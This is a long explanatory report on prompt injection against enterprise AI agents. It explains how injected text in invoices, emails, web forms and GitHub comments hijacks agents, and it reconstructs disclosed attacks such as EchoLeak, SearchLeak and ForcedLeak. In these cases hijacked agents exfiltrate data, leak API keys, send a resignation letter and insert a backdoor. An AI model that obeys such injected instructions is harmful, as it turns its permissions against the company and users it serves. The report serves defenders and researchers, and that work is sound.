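# Prompt injection against worker AI agents in enterprise deployments

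## What are worker agents, and what is prompt injection?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts instructions into text that the software should only process, such as an email, a web page or an invoice, and the model follows them. If the model can only write text, the result is a wrong or embarrassing answer. If it can also send email, query a company's database or change a payment record, the attacker can make it do some of these things on their behalf.

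Companies now delegate tasks to AI agents, which are language models that work towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. A worker agent carries out a delegated task, such as reading support tickets or matching invoices to purchase orders. The task may come from a person or another agent, and a company may add a checking agent to judge what the worker has produced or is about to do. The checking agent also has to read text, some of which may come from an attacker. How well agents can check each other therefore depends on how the attack works, which starts with how a model takes in text.

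### From language model to agent

A language model receives a piece of text and produces a likely continuation. In *How coding agents work*, the software developer Simon Willison gives the example of a model completing an unfinished sentence about a cat with the word "mat". The model processes text as tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or fragments of words. Its context is everything available to it when it produces its next output. In a workplace product, the context usually starts with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the product's builder writes and the user does not see. The user's messages and the model's earlier replies follow.

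The model keeps nothing from one output to the next. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, stores the conversation as a growing transcript and sends it back to the model to read from the beginning at every turn.

A model can only produce text, so it acts on the world through tool calls, which are structured requests that software executes. The harness puts a description of each available tool into the context, with the format for requesting it. In Willison's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the model produces a short line naming the weather tool and the city. The harness recognises the line, runs the lookup and adds the result to the transcript. The model then runs again on the longer transcript and writes the answer. The harness would handle a request to delete a file in much the same way, provided the tool existed and the permissions allowed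 it.

A system that repeats that cycle is an agent. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition he settled on after collecting 211 others on Twitter. At each turn, the model reads the context and produces either a tool call or a final answer. After a tool call, the harness adds the result to the context and the model reads it again. This continues until the model reaches the goal or a limit stops the run.

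Two features of this loop matter for security. First, anything a tool returns, including text written by strangers, becomes part of the input the model uses to produce its next tool call. Second, because the harness resends the transcript at each step, a sentence that arrived at the second step is still there at the tenth, unless the harness has trimmed it.

### How companies arrange agents

The simplest arrangement is a single assistant with access to an employee's email and files. The employee might ask it to find the latest message about a trip, pull out the flight number and forward it to a colleague. The assistant needs a search tool and a sending tool to do this, and it reads whatever the search returns, no matter who sent it.

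A coding agent works inside a software pipeline, where it reads the company's code, bug reports and the documentation of outside packages, then edits files and runs commands. Most such agents have a dozen or more tools, according to Willison, and the most powerful of these execute code. Anyone who can file a bug report, or publish a package that the company uses, can write text that the agent may read.

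Larger jobs may go to an orchestrator, an agent that splits a request into parts, gives them to worker agents and combines the results. For a finance department's month-end request, the orchestrator might assign one worker to the invoices and another to the ledger, then write up what they return. Willison decided against adding "set by a user" to the definition of an agent's goal because in Anthropic's products Claude Code and Claude Research, another model already sets goals for sub-agents. The worker receives its task as text in its context, and the orchestrator receives the worker's report the same way.

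Agents are now common in big companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation had moved beyond piloting agents to scaling them in at least one business function, up from 27% the year before. At smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%. Coding agents were being scaled at 31% of the larger organisations.

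These are self-reports, mostly from executives and senior managers, and the sample leans towards adopters, with nearly nine in ten respondents saying their organisation regularly used AI in some function. AI use was much lower in the US Census Bureau's nationally representative survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper built on that survey, reports that 18% of American firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. The two surveys are compatible because they cover different populations. Agents must still be unusual in the typical American firm, which is small, but a large share of employees work somewhere that has them or soon will.

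### How the problem got its name

In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a passage from English to French. The passage was itself an instruction to drop the translation and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning to the request that the passage might contain directions meant to trick the model.

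The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security flaw in any product built the same way, and proposed calling it "prompt injection". Others had noticed the flaw earlier that year, and the phrase had appeared in a tweet in May, but Willison's post popularized it.

The name refers to SQL injection, a much older flaw in software that uses databases. Programs use the SQL language to send commands to databases. If a program builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed into a form, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to execute it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Willison hoped that language models would get an equivalent, with one slot for instructions and another for data,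 but in an April 2023 update he judged this extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how the models worked at the time.

The early cases were direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types hostile text into the product. Three days after Willison's post, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work. Twitter users soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. The start-up was embarrassed, but the bot could only tweet, and the people reading its replies were the ones who had written the hostile text.

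### Injection through retrieved content

In indirect prompt injection, the hostile text is in content that the agent retrieves. The user has typed nothing unusual and may never see the text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named this form and demonstrated it against real products.

One target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. A sidebar in Microsoft's browser let the assistant read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in a part of a page that browsers do not display, and the assistant followed them. In one test, the instructions told it to get the user's real name without raising suspicion but did not say how. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. The assistant answered, then asked about the user's plans for that day and their work. When it learned that the user was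 a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name.

The team also built its own test applications on OpenAI models, with tools for web search, email, an address book and stored notes. An assistant that read a hostile email forwarded it to the user's contacts, where other assistants might read it. Another saved part of the hostile text in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up their last conversation, when it began following the instructions again. The attacks were less effective against GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Instructions in the comments of an outside package could influence its suggestions in small examples, but the effect dropped sharply in larger programs.

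Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks were possible but did not measure how often they happen. Their test applications worked on prepared content and could not reach real systems. Still, they identified automated pipelines that process incoming data with little oversight as a likely target, and worker agents now operate in that setting.

Agents have made that warning more important. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a review of 40 published tests of agent behaviour, notes that a chatbot with web search also faces indirect injection. But an agent gathers text from more sources, chains tool calls together and works with less supervision. Its mistakes are also harder to reverse. A company can filter a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but filtering an agent's output can't undo an email it has already sent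 or a payment it has made.

### An invoice that addresses the agent

Suppose a manufacturer uses a worker agent to process several hundred supplier invoices a month. The agent can open attachments, look up purchase orders, update supplier records and queue payments. One invoice has the usual reference number, list of parts and total, but it also contains a request near the bottom for any AI system handling the document to replace the bank account on file for a different supplier.

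The agent calls the tool that opens the attachment, and the harness adds the invoice's text to the context, below the company's instructions. The agent should next look up the purchase order. If the injection succeeds, its next tool call instead changes the other supplier's bank account details, and the harness executes the call because updating supplier records is part of the agent's job. This happens without anyone stealing a password or breaking into the company's network. The agent is now a hijacked agent, meaning that it is following injected instructions instead of doing its assigned task.

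Authority over a worker agent starts with the company, which chose the model, wrote the system prompt and granted the tools. The user, say an accounts clerk, has authority within limits the company sets. The clerk can tell the agent to delay one supplier's payment until Friday, but perhaps cannot raise the payment limit. The agent acts with the company's permissions and has no authority to widen its own task. An orchestrator that assigns work to the agent only passes on authority from the company and the user.

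The fourth party is the outside author of the invoice, who has no authority over the agent. That author may be the supplier, someone who broke into the supplier's email, or a stranger who sent a forgery. The company cannot tell which from the document alone, so every invoice counts as untrusted data, even an honest one. Untrusted data is content that someone without authority over the agent could have written or altered.

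The agent cannot ignore the outside author's text, because it needs the total, the due date and the reference number to process the invoice. An invoice may also contain a legitimate request, such as payment within thirty days, which the agent should record as the supplier's terms and handle under the company's policy. The sentence about the bank account is an attack because its author is trying to direct the agent without any right to do so, regardless of the sentence's grammar or politeness.

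### The difference from jailbreaking

Prompt injection is an attack on an application that combines trusted text with untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a running series of posts, makes this combination part of the definition and objects to using the term for jailbreaking, as people often do. In jailbreaking, a user gets a model to break the safety rules built into it, for instance by coaxing it into giving instructions for making a weapon. The usual harm from a jailbreak is an embarrassing screenshot, while the harm from an injection depends on what the application can access and do.

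Confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking can lead a company to buy the wrong protection. A detector trained on jailbreaks has learned to recognize attempts to get forbidden material. An email asking an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address contains no such material, and the assistant's own user might legitimately make the same request. To tell the two requests apart, a detector would need information about who wrote each one and what that person may ask for, which the text alone does not establish.

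Prompt injection and jailbreaking can overlap. An injected instruction may use a jailbreak to get past the model's training, and Greshake and colleagues did this in some of their tests. They found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak into the chat window, where Microsoft had put its filter, but followed jailbreak text that arrived through a web page.

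## How does an instruction in a document become an agent's action?

When the invoice agent opens an attachment, the harness passes the company's system prompt, the clerk's request and the invoice to the model. These texts come from authors with very different authority, but the harness joins them into one sequence, and the model computes its next output from all of it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) describes the parts as "glued together into a sequence of tokens".

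### One sequence, no field for the author

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each layer of a transformer, every token's internal representation takes in information from the tokens before it. The model computes a score for each pair of tokens, and a higher score lets more information pass from the earlier token to the later one. Engineers call this process attention. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, write the score in simplified form as

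a_ij = (h_i · h_j) / √d

where h_i and h_j are the lists of numbers that represent the two tokens, and d is the length of each list. The formula has no term for who wrote either token. Anything the model picks up about the source of a sentence has to come from the sequence itself, such as the sentence's wording, its position or a label placed in front of it.

The harness puts a role marker before each part of the sequence to show whether it comes from the system prompt, the user, the model itself or a tool. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user and to treat a tool's output as information, not as instructions. But the markers are themselves tokens. An operating system can stop a program from opening a file, but nothing in the harness stops text behind a "tool" marker from influencing the next tool call. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language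 Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes role labels as good engineering practice that does "not create a hard security boundary".

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much these role markers affect which role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical under every marker, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect. The researchers then ran it on 200 real conversations in each of four open models. When they placed users' messages behind the marker for tool output, the classifier still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the messages were user text, and the probability for tool output never exceeded 20%. These models internally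 represent a sentence that reads like a user's request as user text, even when it is labelled as tool output.

Markers do have some influence. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that in most of the open models tested, much of a marker's authority came from a learned internal representation, which training to follow instructions had strengthened. The two findings are compatible because models learn to weigh a marker against other signals, and the marker's strength varies from model to model.

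### From text to executed call

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent loop formally. At step k, the model assigns each possible action a_k a probability π(a_k | c_{k−1}), given the context so far, c_{k−1}. The action is either to stop or to call a tool with particular arguments. After a call, the context grows to c_k, which includes the result.

Once an agent opens an attached invoice, the invoice's text becomes part of the model's context and can change the probability of every later action. An injection succeeds when it makes the model produce the tool call the attacker wants.

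Wen and colleagues distinguish two ways injected text can change what an agent does. It can change the control flow, meaning which tools the agent calls and in what order. For example, the invoice agent might update a supplier's record when it should have looked up a purchase order. The text can also change the data without changing the control flow, so that the agent queues a payment at the usual moment but with the wrong account number. A reviewer who looked only at the list of tools called would miss the second kind of change.

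Hostile text that arrives early also has more chances to work, because the model processes it again at every step. Wen and colleagues tested this with undefended agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents with tools. In tasks of four steps, attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the injected text arrived at the first step, 15% at the second, 6% at the third and never at the fourth. Part of this decline occurs simply because an agent near the end of its task has few tool calls left to redirect.

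As its last step, the model outputs a short structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The harness can check that the tool exists, that the arguments have the right format and that the agent's account has permission. A request that the invoice's author caused will pass all three checks if the clerk could have caused the same one. The request carries no provenance (a record of where data came from and what it was derived from), so the harness cannot determine whether the clerk's words or the invoice author's led to it. The harness runs the call with the agent's own permissions.

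### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

The fix for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The database engine parses a command template with empty slots before it inserts the visitor's text as a value. If a visitor types SQL into the surname field, the database treats it as a surname and doesn't run it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, and parameterised queries enforce that difference. In a language model, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour instructions over anything in the data, mark the data, or try to detect attacks, but David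 C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it.

This overstates the case slightly, because Ye and Zhan's findings suggest that trained models do represent the difference between roles, though unreliably. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that nothing enforces the difference, which is true of the models companies use today.

David C noticed that security staff with web application experience tend to assume that prompt injection works like SQL injection, and so has a proper fix that they need only apply. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches led to safer defaults. Companies are now building language models into most of their software, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches.

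### The confused deputy

David C recommends treating prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. Suppose a company's print server is allowed to write to any folder, and lets each employee choose where to save a log of their print jobs. An employee who has no access to the payroll file enters that file as the log's location, and the server overwrites it. The usual remedy is to make the server check the employee's permissions as well as its own before writing. It can do so because it can identify who sent the request.

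The invoice agent is in the same position as the server. It has permission to update supplier records, so an invoice author who lacks that permission gets the agent to do it. The usual remedy, checking the permissions of whoever requested the update, is hard to apply because the model produced the request from text by the company, the clerk and the outsider together. The harness can't easily tell whose permissions to check. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. The practical advice is to limit what a confused agent could do, and to avoid using language models where a company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

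*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by the part of an agent each concerns, and traces every attack on tool execution to a single cause, "principal trust inversion". In security, a principal is a party on whose behalf a system acts. Chu did the sorting alone, so another reader might have classified some papers differently.

A checking agent can also be a confused deputy. It has the authority to approve or reject another agent's work, and an outsider who can influence its verdict can use that authority.

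### When a hijack does damage

A hijacked agent can do little harm without access to anything valuable. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent can read private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside world. The invoice agent would meet all three if the company also let it send email. An attacker could then submit an invoice that contains instructions to look up other suppliers' prices and email them to the attacker. Security researchers call this exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker can read.

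Removing any one of the conditions prevents the theft. The agent's means of sending data out is generally the easiest to restrict, although it comes in many forms. An agent that can load an image from the web, or show its user a link to click, can send data out in the image's or link's address. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that OpenAI began rolling out for ChatGPT in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests for this reason. Willison welcomed it because the limits don't depend on an AI system's judgement. OpenAI warns that injected text could still reach the model and affect its answers.

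That warning matters more for agents that change things. If instructions in an invoice cause the agent to replace a supplier's bank account number with the attacker's, the attacker can receive payments without the agent reading private data or sending any out. The attack needs only untrusted content and a tool that can alter something of value. David C puts the worst case at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, which is a better guide for this kind of agent than the trifecta.

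OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test attack on the company's browser agent that began with a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. This harm did not require the attacker to receive any private data. OpenAI also lists sending money and deleting cloud files among the possible consequences.

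Harm can also come through an agent's advice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied a seller who controls only the text about its own product. GPT-5 acted as the assistant, and six language models played the users it advised, in three simulated environments. Adding the seller's injected text made users more likely to choose the product in all 18 combinations of user and environment, by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points depending on the environment. The agent used what it legitimately knew about the user to argue for the seller's product, without gaining any permissions or sending private data to the seller.

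Real buyers may be harder to persuade than simulated ones, and the product always met the user's core requirements. Still, a company that uses an agent to shortlist vendors could make a worse purchase and find no forbidden action in its logs.

### Is the flaw permanent?

At a security conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Specialists disagree about what would count as resolving it. Some hold that no amount of training can make this kind of model safe, while others treat injection as a failure rate that training can make low enough for the agent to be useful.

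Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) make the most formal argument that prompt injection is a permanent problem, in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They start from the minimum requirement that rewording untrusted text without changing its meaning should not change which tool calls the model authorises. They then argue in three steps that training cannot guarantee this.

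The first step concerns how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal representations. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sets of representations have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9, even an ideal classifier would be wrong 5% of the time. The error disappears only if the sets are completely separate, and Pant and colleagues assume they are not. The second step is that untrusted text always feeds into the computation that produces tool calls, because a model that gave it no attention could not use it. The third is that anyone can reword a sentence in endless ways, while training covers a finite number of them. Good behaviour on the wordings in training therefore proves nothing about the rest.

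Pant and colleagues show that training alone cannot guarantee that a model will behave the same way on a new wording. In the last step of their proof, they conclude that the behaviour differs, which doesn't follow. The proof therefore doesn't establish that any particular model will fail, and it gives no failure rate. In their own small test, two open models refused all five injected requests.

Ye and colleagues placed a fixed command to send out a private file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied the text around the command over 1,000 attempts. They used a classifier to measure how strongly the model represented the command as coming from the user. The agent sent the file 2% of the time when this measure was lowest and 70% of the time when it was highest. They infer that when current models resist an injection, it is mostly because they recognise a familiar attack, not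 because they register where the text came from. If so, new attacks will keep working until developers train against them. The four models whose internal activity they measured had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger models may represent roles more clearly.

OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams, which persist although people have learned to manage them. But it expects to keep reducing the risk. The company used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to train an automated attacker against its browser agent. It then trains the agent on the attacks that work. In *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, The Decoder objects to the comparison with scams, arguing that people can be taught to spot a scam, whereas prompt injection needs a technical fix that only OpenAI can make.

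Training agents to resist injection also requires well-chosen attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may contain unnoticed repeats of the same attack.

The optimists' strongest result is an evaluation that Anthropic published in August 2026. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in auto mode, in which automated checks largely replace the user's approval of each action. The firm used 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested. Willison hoped that Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. He also doubted that auto mode could catch a malicious software package whose installation looked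 like a normal part of the job.

Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. These attempts came from only 72 scenarios, so they were not fully independent and the uncertainty is larger. Whether such a rate is low enough depends on who is attacking. Willison argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker looks for the 1% that gets through. If each hostile invoice had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 300 of them would have a 95% chance of at least one success. That risk might be acceptable for an agent that drafts summaries, but it is hard to justify for one that can change bank details.

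These results don't contradict the theorem, which rules out guaranteed protection but doesn't determine how often attacks succeed. The theorem also covers only models that process trusted and untrusted text in the same way. Pant and colleagues exempt designs that keep the two apart by construction, and systems where software outside the model authorises the tool calls. If they are right, the flaw is permanent in today's standard design but not in every possible language model.

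Zhang and colleagues built a model of the exempt kind. The application labels each token as coming from the system prompt, the model itself, the user or an untrusted source, and a new term in the attention score depends only on those labels. The term starts out strongly negative where the user's text or the model's output would attend to untrusted text, so little information passes from the untrusted text. They added this term to small open models and trained the models to use it. In their main model, which has 8 billion parameters, the new design cut the injection success rate from between 17% and 33% across four test sets to close to zero. It also held up against attackers with full access to the model's internals.

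The training examples were easier to handle than an invoice would be, however. Zhang and colleagues labelled only the injected passage as untrusted and the rest of the document as trusted. A company could do this only if it already knew where the injection was. Otherwise, it would have to label the whole invoice untrusted, and the agent would then need to find the total, the due date and the reference number in text it was trained to suppress.

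## What has happened in enterprise products?

Companies have connected AI models to mailboxes, customer records and source code without waiting for a model that keeps trusted and untrusted text apart. Security researchers have spent more than three years showing what an outsider can do with that access, and their demonstrations make up most of the public record. A researcher finds a flaw, shows that it can be exploited and reports it to the vendor, who usually fixes it before there is any sign of abuse.

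There is less evidence about injections in the wild, meaning hostile instructions that strangers have put on live web pages or in real emails. These injections show that people are attempting attacks, but they seldom show whether any agent followed the instructions. Attacks with confirmed damage are even rarer.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. It answers an employee's question by searching the emails and files the employee has permission to read and adding what it finds to the model's context. More than 10,000 businesses were using it by mid-2024. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a company's data through Copilot by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. It is listed publicly as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

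*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Security's account. The attacker needs only an employee's email address, not a password, malware or access to Copilot. The attacker sends the employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, and the employee does not have to open it. Later, the employee asks Copilot a routine work question. Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents, which puts the attacker's instructions and the company's data in the same context. The model follows the instructions, picks out sensitive details and writes them into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loads the image automatically, and the request for it carries the details to the attacker's server. The employee sees what looks like a broken image, and the answer doesn't mention the email.

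Copilot was the confused deputy here, since it could read files that the attacker could not.

Microsoft had three defences against this kind of attack, and all of them failed. A classifier screened incoming content for injected instructions, but it did not recognise the email's wording as an attack. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule restricted the sites from which the page could load images. Both were ordinary software controls with gaps in their coverage, which a vendor can close once someone reports them.

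Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft began work on it in the spring and finished the fix on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to do anything. It published an advisory on 11 June 2025, the day Aim Security released its research. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. That statement covers only what Microsoft could detect, and a victim would have had little reason to report a broken image. But nothing in the public record contradicts it, so EchoLeak counts as a demonstration rather than a known attack.

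The only known exfiltration using EchoLeak was Aim Security's own test, though Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of an injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. Similar tests had been done before. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists demonstrations of data theft from Slack's assistant and from Copilot itself in August 2024. EchoLeak was new in that the victim did not have to click on anything.

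To address the flaw, according to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now strips some links and embedded images from outside content before the model reads it, and has reportedly given customers a way to keep outside messages out of Copilot's reach in some settings. Copilot will then miss some messages that are relevant to the question. Neither change enables the model to tell an outsider's instruction from a colleague's.

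### Other flaws that researchers demonstrated

A year after EchoLeak, the security company Varonis found another data-leaking flaw in the same product. Its report *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to a genuine Microsoft address. When an employee clicked the link, it opened Copilot's enterprise search with a query the attacker had written, and the model treated the query as instructions. It searched the employee's mailbox and, as in EchoLeak, sent out what it found as part of an image address. The demonstration stole only the title of an email, but titles often contain login codes. The attacker could also have reached meeting notes and any company file the employee was allowed to open, including salary records.

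In SearchLeak, the hostile text arrived in the slot for the user's own request. Even a model that perfectly separated the user's words from retrieved documents would have followed it, because the software presented a stranger's query as the employee's. Two web flaws, of kinds security engineers have known about for over a decade, then let the data out. Varonis had earlier found a related weakness, Reprompt, in the consumer version of Copilot, and its researchers were surprised to find the same opening in the enterprise version, which was supposed to have extra protection.

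Microsoft has patched SearchLeak. The Next Web reports that the company catalogued the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026. Microsoft rated it critical but scored it only 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Both scores are well below EchoLeak's 9.3, although much the same data was at risk. Part of the difference is probably because flaws score lower when the victim has to click on something, though that requirement does little to reduce the risk at a company whose employees click on Microsoft links all day.

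Salesforce had a similar problem with Agentforce, its product for building agents that work on a company's customer records. Many companies have a website form where potential customers leave their details, and Salesforce stores each entry as a sales lead. In 2025, Noma Security showed that an attacker could enter instructions in such a form and cause an agent that later processed the lead to send them customer data. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives its severity as 9.4.

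Salesforce restricted where data could go, but its list of approved addresses included a web domain whose registration had lapsed. Brodt and colleagues note that anyone could have bought it for $5. Salesforce told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that it had taken the domain back and released patches that stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. After the patches, strangers could still submit text that an agent would read, because the form exists to collect messages from the public.

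In April 2026 another company, Capsule Security, found that attackers could again use public forms to extract corporate data, this time from Agentforce and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Microsoft and Salesforce issued patches, according to *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. Google's enterprise assistant had a comparable flaw, GeminiJack, in December 2025. Brodt and colleagues report that an attacker only had to share a document or calendar invitation with an employee to steal data.

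Outsiders can also reach coding agents through GitHub, a website that hosts many software projects and where strangers can report a problem, propose a change to the code or comment on either. Project owners increasingly let agents read these contributions first. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed that text in a title or comment could hijack Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot agent (SecurityWeek, *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*).

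The hijacked agents leaked access tokens and API keys, the secret codes that let software use a paid service or change a project. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* points out that the attacker needed no server to receive them, because the secrets also appeared on GitHub. Google's agent posted its own key publicly. A company cannot simply stop its agent from posting comments, since that is part of the agent's job. The agents had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta by design.

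According to Guan's own account, which ThreatCluster reposted, Google paid a $1,337 reward for the report. The account also describes three protections that GitHub had built around its agent, in addition to the model's training and instructions. They limited which settings the agent could see, scanned its output for secrets and restricted its network connections, but Guan got past all three. These attacks, like EchoLeak, were demonstrations.

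Claude Code Security Review is particularly relevant here because it is a checking agent. It examines proposed changes for security problems, and the person who proposed the change writes much of what it reads. An attacker could therefore place instructions to the reviewer in the material it reviews. Human reviewers may also miss an attack. Brodt and colleagues report that in August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated an injection that caused GitHub Copilot to insert a backdoor (a hidden way in for the attacker) that could pass human code review.

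### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They argue that "prompt injection" now describes only the first step of many attacks, which have come to resemble malware, and they propose calling the whole attack "promptware". To compare the cases, they borrow the idea of a kill chain, the sequence of stages in an attack. This helps defenders because blocking any necessary stage stops the attack, even if the hostile text has already reached the model.

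Their chain has seven stages. Hostile text enters the model's context (initial access) and gets the model to do something its training or instructions forbid (privilege escalation). The text may make the model find out which files and tools it can reach (reconnaissance). It may last beyond a single exchange, for instance in the product's long-term memory (persistence). If the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker, the attacker can control it remotely (command and control). The attack may spread to other agents, users or applications (lateral movement), as when researchers got one of ServiceNow's agents to use another. The last stage is the theft, payment or other harm the attacker wanted (actions on objective).

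Attackers can skip stages, and none of the 36 cases had more than five. The numbers by period are as follows.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 |

By this count, 22 of the 36 cases had four or more stages. The paper's abstract gives the number as "at least twenty-one". That figure is separate from the 21 cases that date from 2025 or later, 15 of which had four or more stages.

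The trend is weaker than it appears from the totals. None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with 58% of cases in 2024 and 71% after that, so most of the rise rests on a comparison with three early cases. Brodt and colleagues also conclude that persistence and lateral movement have become standard components of these attacks. Persistence appeared in 12 of the 21 recent cases and lateral movement in eight, so their figures support the conclusion better for persistence.

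The number of stages in an attack also depends on how each stage is defined. Brodt and colleagues count an email in a searchable mailbox as persistence, because the assistant may retrieve it repeatedly. This gives EchoLeak and ForcedLeak four stages each. They would have three if persistence covered only instructions stored in the product's own memory. Command and control is less open to interpretation, and only two of the 36 cases achieved it through the model alone. One was Reprompt, in which Copilot kept fetching new instructions from the attacker's server.

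Brodt and colleagues chose the cases in their review for prominence, and nearly all are researchers' demonstrations. Researchers have good reason to publish their most elaborate work, so the review is convincing evidence of what the products made possible, but weaker evidence of what criminals do. The attacks of 2023 mostly got a chatbot to leak a conversation or give a wrong answer. Of the 21 recent cases, seven involved coding assistants, several of which ran the attacker's code, and six involved enterprise tools with access to company data.

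### Injections in the wild

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, to find out what real attackers were doing. Searching for phrases typical of injections mostly turned up articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had Google's Gemini model sort the candidates by apparent purpose and then checked the results by hand.

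Much of what remained was harmless. Some site owners had hidden joke instructions to change an assistant's tone, and others had added context for AI-written summaries of their pages. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over their competitors. Some sites tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data or delete a user's files, and these were crude. Google found no significant use of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

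The number of malicious injections nevertheless rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be dozens of pages or thousands. The scan could find only injections with familiar wording, and the archive leaves out most social media and everything behind a login. It also leaves out most of what worker agents read, including invoices, which an attacker could use to change a supplier's bank details.

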